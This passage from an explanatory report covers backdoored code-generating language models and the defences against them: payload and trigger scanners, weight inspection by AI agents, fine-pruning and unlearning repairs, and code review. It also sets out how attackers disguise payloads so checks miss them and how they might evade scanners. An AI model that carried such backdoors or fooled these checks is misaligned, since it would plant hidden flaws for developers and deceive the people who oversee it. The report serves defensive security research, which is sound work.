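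BAIT, a scanner for general language models, did much worse. It also tries every possible first token, but it looks for continuations that repeat the same tokens, which suits a backdoor that always produces the same sentence. A poisoned code model might open "index.html" in one project and "order.html" in another before making the same unsafe call, and BAIT treats these as different. Even when the researchers gave it the payload's first token, BAIT recovered the payload from only 36 of the 84 models. It also flagged 19 of the 27 clean models, because harmless code can be very repetitive. After the token "month", for example, a model may list the months of the year whatever the prompt, and BAIT mistakes the list for a payload. Adding GPT-5 mini's check removed these false alarms, but the combination found only 18 of the poisoned models.

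Much of CodeScan's accuracy seems to come from the check by GPT-5 mini. When the researchers skipped the comparison of structures and had GPT-5 mini examine the continuations for every token, the results were nearly as good, but the scan took three times as long. This simpler version had an advantage, because the researchers gave it the payload's first token if it ran out of time.

CodeScan's main weakness is that the user must name the flaw in advance. A cautious user might scan for all 25 flaws on MITRE's list of the most dangerous ones. If each scan independently had a 7.4% chance of a false alarm, a clean model would fail at least one scan 85% of the time. The 7.4% estimate comes from two errors in 27 tests, so the true rate is uncertain. The researchers also stopped each scan after six hours, which left less time for false alarms, and took their prompts from the collection they had used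 to test CodeBreaker. A user's own prompts might resemble the attacker's training data less closely.

Yan and colleagues tried to evade CodeScan in two ways. Poisoning a smaller share of the data did not help, because CodeScan could recover the payload even when the attack rarely succeeded. Training one model to produce three versions of the Flask payload worked slightly better. CodeScan missed one version, but the model rarely produced that version for developers either, with two successes in 20 prompts at k = 5. An attacker might do better by training the model to continue safely after the payload's first token when the trigger is absent, which would undermine the finding that CodeScan relies on.

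### Searching the weights

A buyer with access to the weights can look for the trigger instead of the payload. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that does this and works even when the payload is unknown. It relies on their finding that poisoned models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. In tests, the poisoned models often reproduced whole training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects text fragments that recur in this output and tries each one in front of ordinary prompts.

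A real trigger makes the model's output less varied and different from what it would otherwise write. It also changes the model's attention weights. For a candidate trigger of $X$ tokens in an input of $N$ tokens, the scanner calculates

$$\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij},$$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. A low value means that the rest of the prompt hardly draws on the candidate, which suggests that the model processes it separately.

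TechForge (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Models that write insecure code are harder to detect because the code varies with the request, which makes the signs weaker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six such models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

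The method also relies on the trigger being a piece of text that the model will reproduce. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional series, however the user expressed it. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the trigger. The test used one sampling setting instead of 510, so it may understate what the full scanner would find. Still, the scanner would probably miss a formatting style such as Yapf's, which is not a recurring phrase either.

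Defenders can also monitor a model for the moment when a backdoor becomes active. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect imminent misbehaviour. In controlled tests, they distinguished it from normal behaviour almost perfectly, without information about the trigger. They may fail on other kinds of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade them.

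The February scanner would probably extract nothing from the models that Zeng and colleagues altered, because changing a few neurons directly leaves little or no poisoned training data to memorise. The researchers instead asked two AI agents to inspect the weights. Each agent examined 114 altered models and 103 unaltered ones, with a new session and up to two hours for each model. It could run the model but had no original to compare it with. The table shows the verdicts in per cent.

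| Agent and models inspected | Judged altered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, altered | 73 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra, unaltered | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, altered | 56 | 41 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, unaltered | 2 | 93 | 5 |

Astra could warn a buyer about a model, but it never declared one clean. Opus did, but 47 of the models it declared clean had been altered. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the threat as detectable by frontier agents. That is true for most of these models, but a large share went undetected.

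Zeng and colleagues also built a faster detector from five measurements of the weights, two of them suggested by how the agents had searched. It found 32 of 35 altered models and wrongly flagged three of 31 unaltered ones (9.7%). If one in 1,000 models on a download site were altered, a detector with these rates would raise more than 100 false alarms for each altered model it found. All the altered models were versions of the same three originals, changed by the same method, so the detector may miss other kinds of tampering.

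Comparing a model with its original is more reliable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft recommends this comparison before deployment and after every update. It can expose the neuron method because that attack changes a few weights by a lot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. It would be less useful against a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, because those changes would look much like legitimate ones. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the neuron method.

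### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A buyer who suspects a model is poisoned can try to repair it. Fine-pruning, an older method, removes the neurons that are least active on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them, and then fine-tunes the model on clean data. In 2023, the TrojanPuzzle paper tested this method on small CodeGen models that it had poisoned with the path-traversal flaw. The repair removed 4% of the neurons in some layers and trained the models ten times on 10,000 clean files. A second test included ten poisoned files among the 10,000. The table shows attack@10 in per cent.

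| Attack | Before repair | After repair with clean files | After repair with ten poisoned files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open payload | 80 | 55 | 65 |
| COVERT | 77.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 55 | 25 | 25 |

The repair weakened all three attacks but removed none of them. After only three passes, the version with ten poisoned files had no benefit, so the method needs cleaning data that the buyer can trust. It is also unclear how much the pruning contributed, because in the same study the attacks weakened by a similar amount when the researchers kept training on the poisoned data for ten passes instead of two.

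Fine-pruning might work better against the attack by Zeng and colleagues, which uses neurons that normally have little effect on the output. They point out that these neurons are candidates for pruning, but that this doesn't show a given pruning method would remove the payload.

Fine-tuning on clean examples without pruning worked much better on Zhan and colleagues' coding agents than on Tran and colleagues' model. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a different kind of fine-tuning. The defender first trains the model to respond to a new, known trigger with a known action, then trains it to behave normally when that trigger appears. The defender hopes that unlearning the known backdoor also removes the hidden one.

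Their agents ran on Qwen3-8B and handled everyday tasks, office work and banking in a simulation. The hidden triggers included the user's city, the user's network address and the language of the request. The payloads included deleting a folder of login keys and transferring money. In 115 experiments, installing the known backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the hidden ones. Some of the others survived in a changed form, in which the attacker's trigger caused the defender's action.

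The unlearning step removed most of what was left. The hidden backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs that included this step. That was the result in 21 of the 22 runs that trained the model simply to complete the user's task, and in 14 of the 18 that trained it to mention the trigger and refuse the malicious action.

Installing the known backdoor left the hidden one intact only when the two triggers were of different types, such as a city and a language. When both were cities, for example, the hidden backdoor was always either gone or redirected. A defender doesn't know which type the attacker chose, so might have to try several. Planting more than one backdoor also helped the attacker. When a model had two to four, installing a known backdoor erased only 36% of them, although unlearning the known one then cleared 19 of 21.

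These results may be too optimistic for real attacks. Huang and colleagues trained every backdoored agent to announce, before acting, that it had detected the trigger, and triggers of the same type shared an announcement. This probably made it easier for one backdoor to overwrite another. The study also covers only one model and no programming tasks. One repaired model no longer acted on the original trigger, but its internal activity still showed traces of it.

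### Checking the code instead

A company can also leave the model as it is and check all the code it writes. Static analysis works well on payloads in their usual form, including those from COVERT and TrojanPuzzle, which hide them only in the training files. But the scanner needs a rule for the flaw, and Meta's CodeShield completely missed three types of flaw in code from Tran and colleagues' model. CodeBreaker rewrites payloads to avoid such rules.

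Functional tests rarely catch a well-chosen payload, because the code still performs the requested task. Tests that try to attack the code can catch it, as they did with Kimi-K3's unsafe YAML importer, but someone has to think of the attack in advance.

AI reviewers have improved a lot. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 300 pieces of vulnerable code covering 15 types of flaw. They disguised half the pieces to evade static analysis and the other half to evade GPT-4 as well. Three models then reviewed the code, either with no hint or with the name of the flaw to look for. The table shows the percentage of flaws the models found.

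| Reviewer | Disguised from scanners, no hint | Disguised from scanners, flaw named | Disguised from GPT-4, no hint | Disguised from GPT-4, flaw named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0 | 67.3 | 12.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3 | 99.3 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

Every piece of code in this test was vulnerable, so a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show how many false alarms developers would face. Newer reviewers also miss some disguised vulnerabilities. In a separate experiment, Yan and colleagues used GPT-5 to write a Flask payload that GPT-5 then missed. CodeScan still recovered this payload from a model the team had poisoned with it.

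Limits on an agent's permissions can work even if nobody recognises the flaw. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic, and requiring a person's approval for risky actions. Isolation could stop a backdoored agent from reading passwords elsewhere on the computer, and a network restriction could stop it from sending them to an unknown server. A person's approval is less dependable, since most of Anthropic's paid testers let a dangerous command through.

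None of these limits would stop an agent from writing an unsafe Flask call, because editing the project's files is its job.

### Whether it matters where a flaw comes from

For common flaws in their usual form, a company that checks all its code thoroughly will find it largely unnecessary to ask whether the model is poisoned. Clean models write so much insecure code that the company needs these checks anyway, and a scanner can detect an SQL injection flaw regardless of who caused it. Better checks would protect developers from both accidents and attacks, whereas a search for backdoors helps only against attacks.

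But an attacker, unlike someone who makes a mistake, can choose a payload that passes the checks. Suppose a company uses two independent checks that each miss 10% of accidental flaws, so that together they miss 1%. If an attacker has tested a payload on both checks beforehand and rewritten it until it passed, both may miss it every time. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which tools the company uses, since most of CodeBreaker's payloads also evaded scanners that weren't used in rewriting them. A company can make this harder by keeping some checks private or changing them often.

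The payload also does not have to be a flaw in the code. A program that imports an attacker's package can be correct in every other respect, and a check that the package name exists in the registry will pass once the attacker has registered it. TrojanPuzzle gives the example of a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend its own libraries over a competitor's. The resulting programs might contain no vulnerabilities for a scanner to report.

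The source of a flaw also matters after a check has found it. A team that treats a planted flaw as an accident will correct the line and keep using the model, which can then suggest the same payload to the next developer. If several flaws have the same unusual form, it is worth testing the model for that payload. CodeScan is easier to use once someone knows which flaw to look for.
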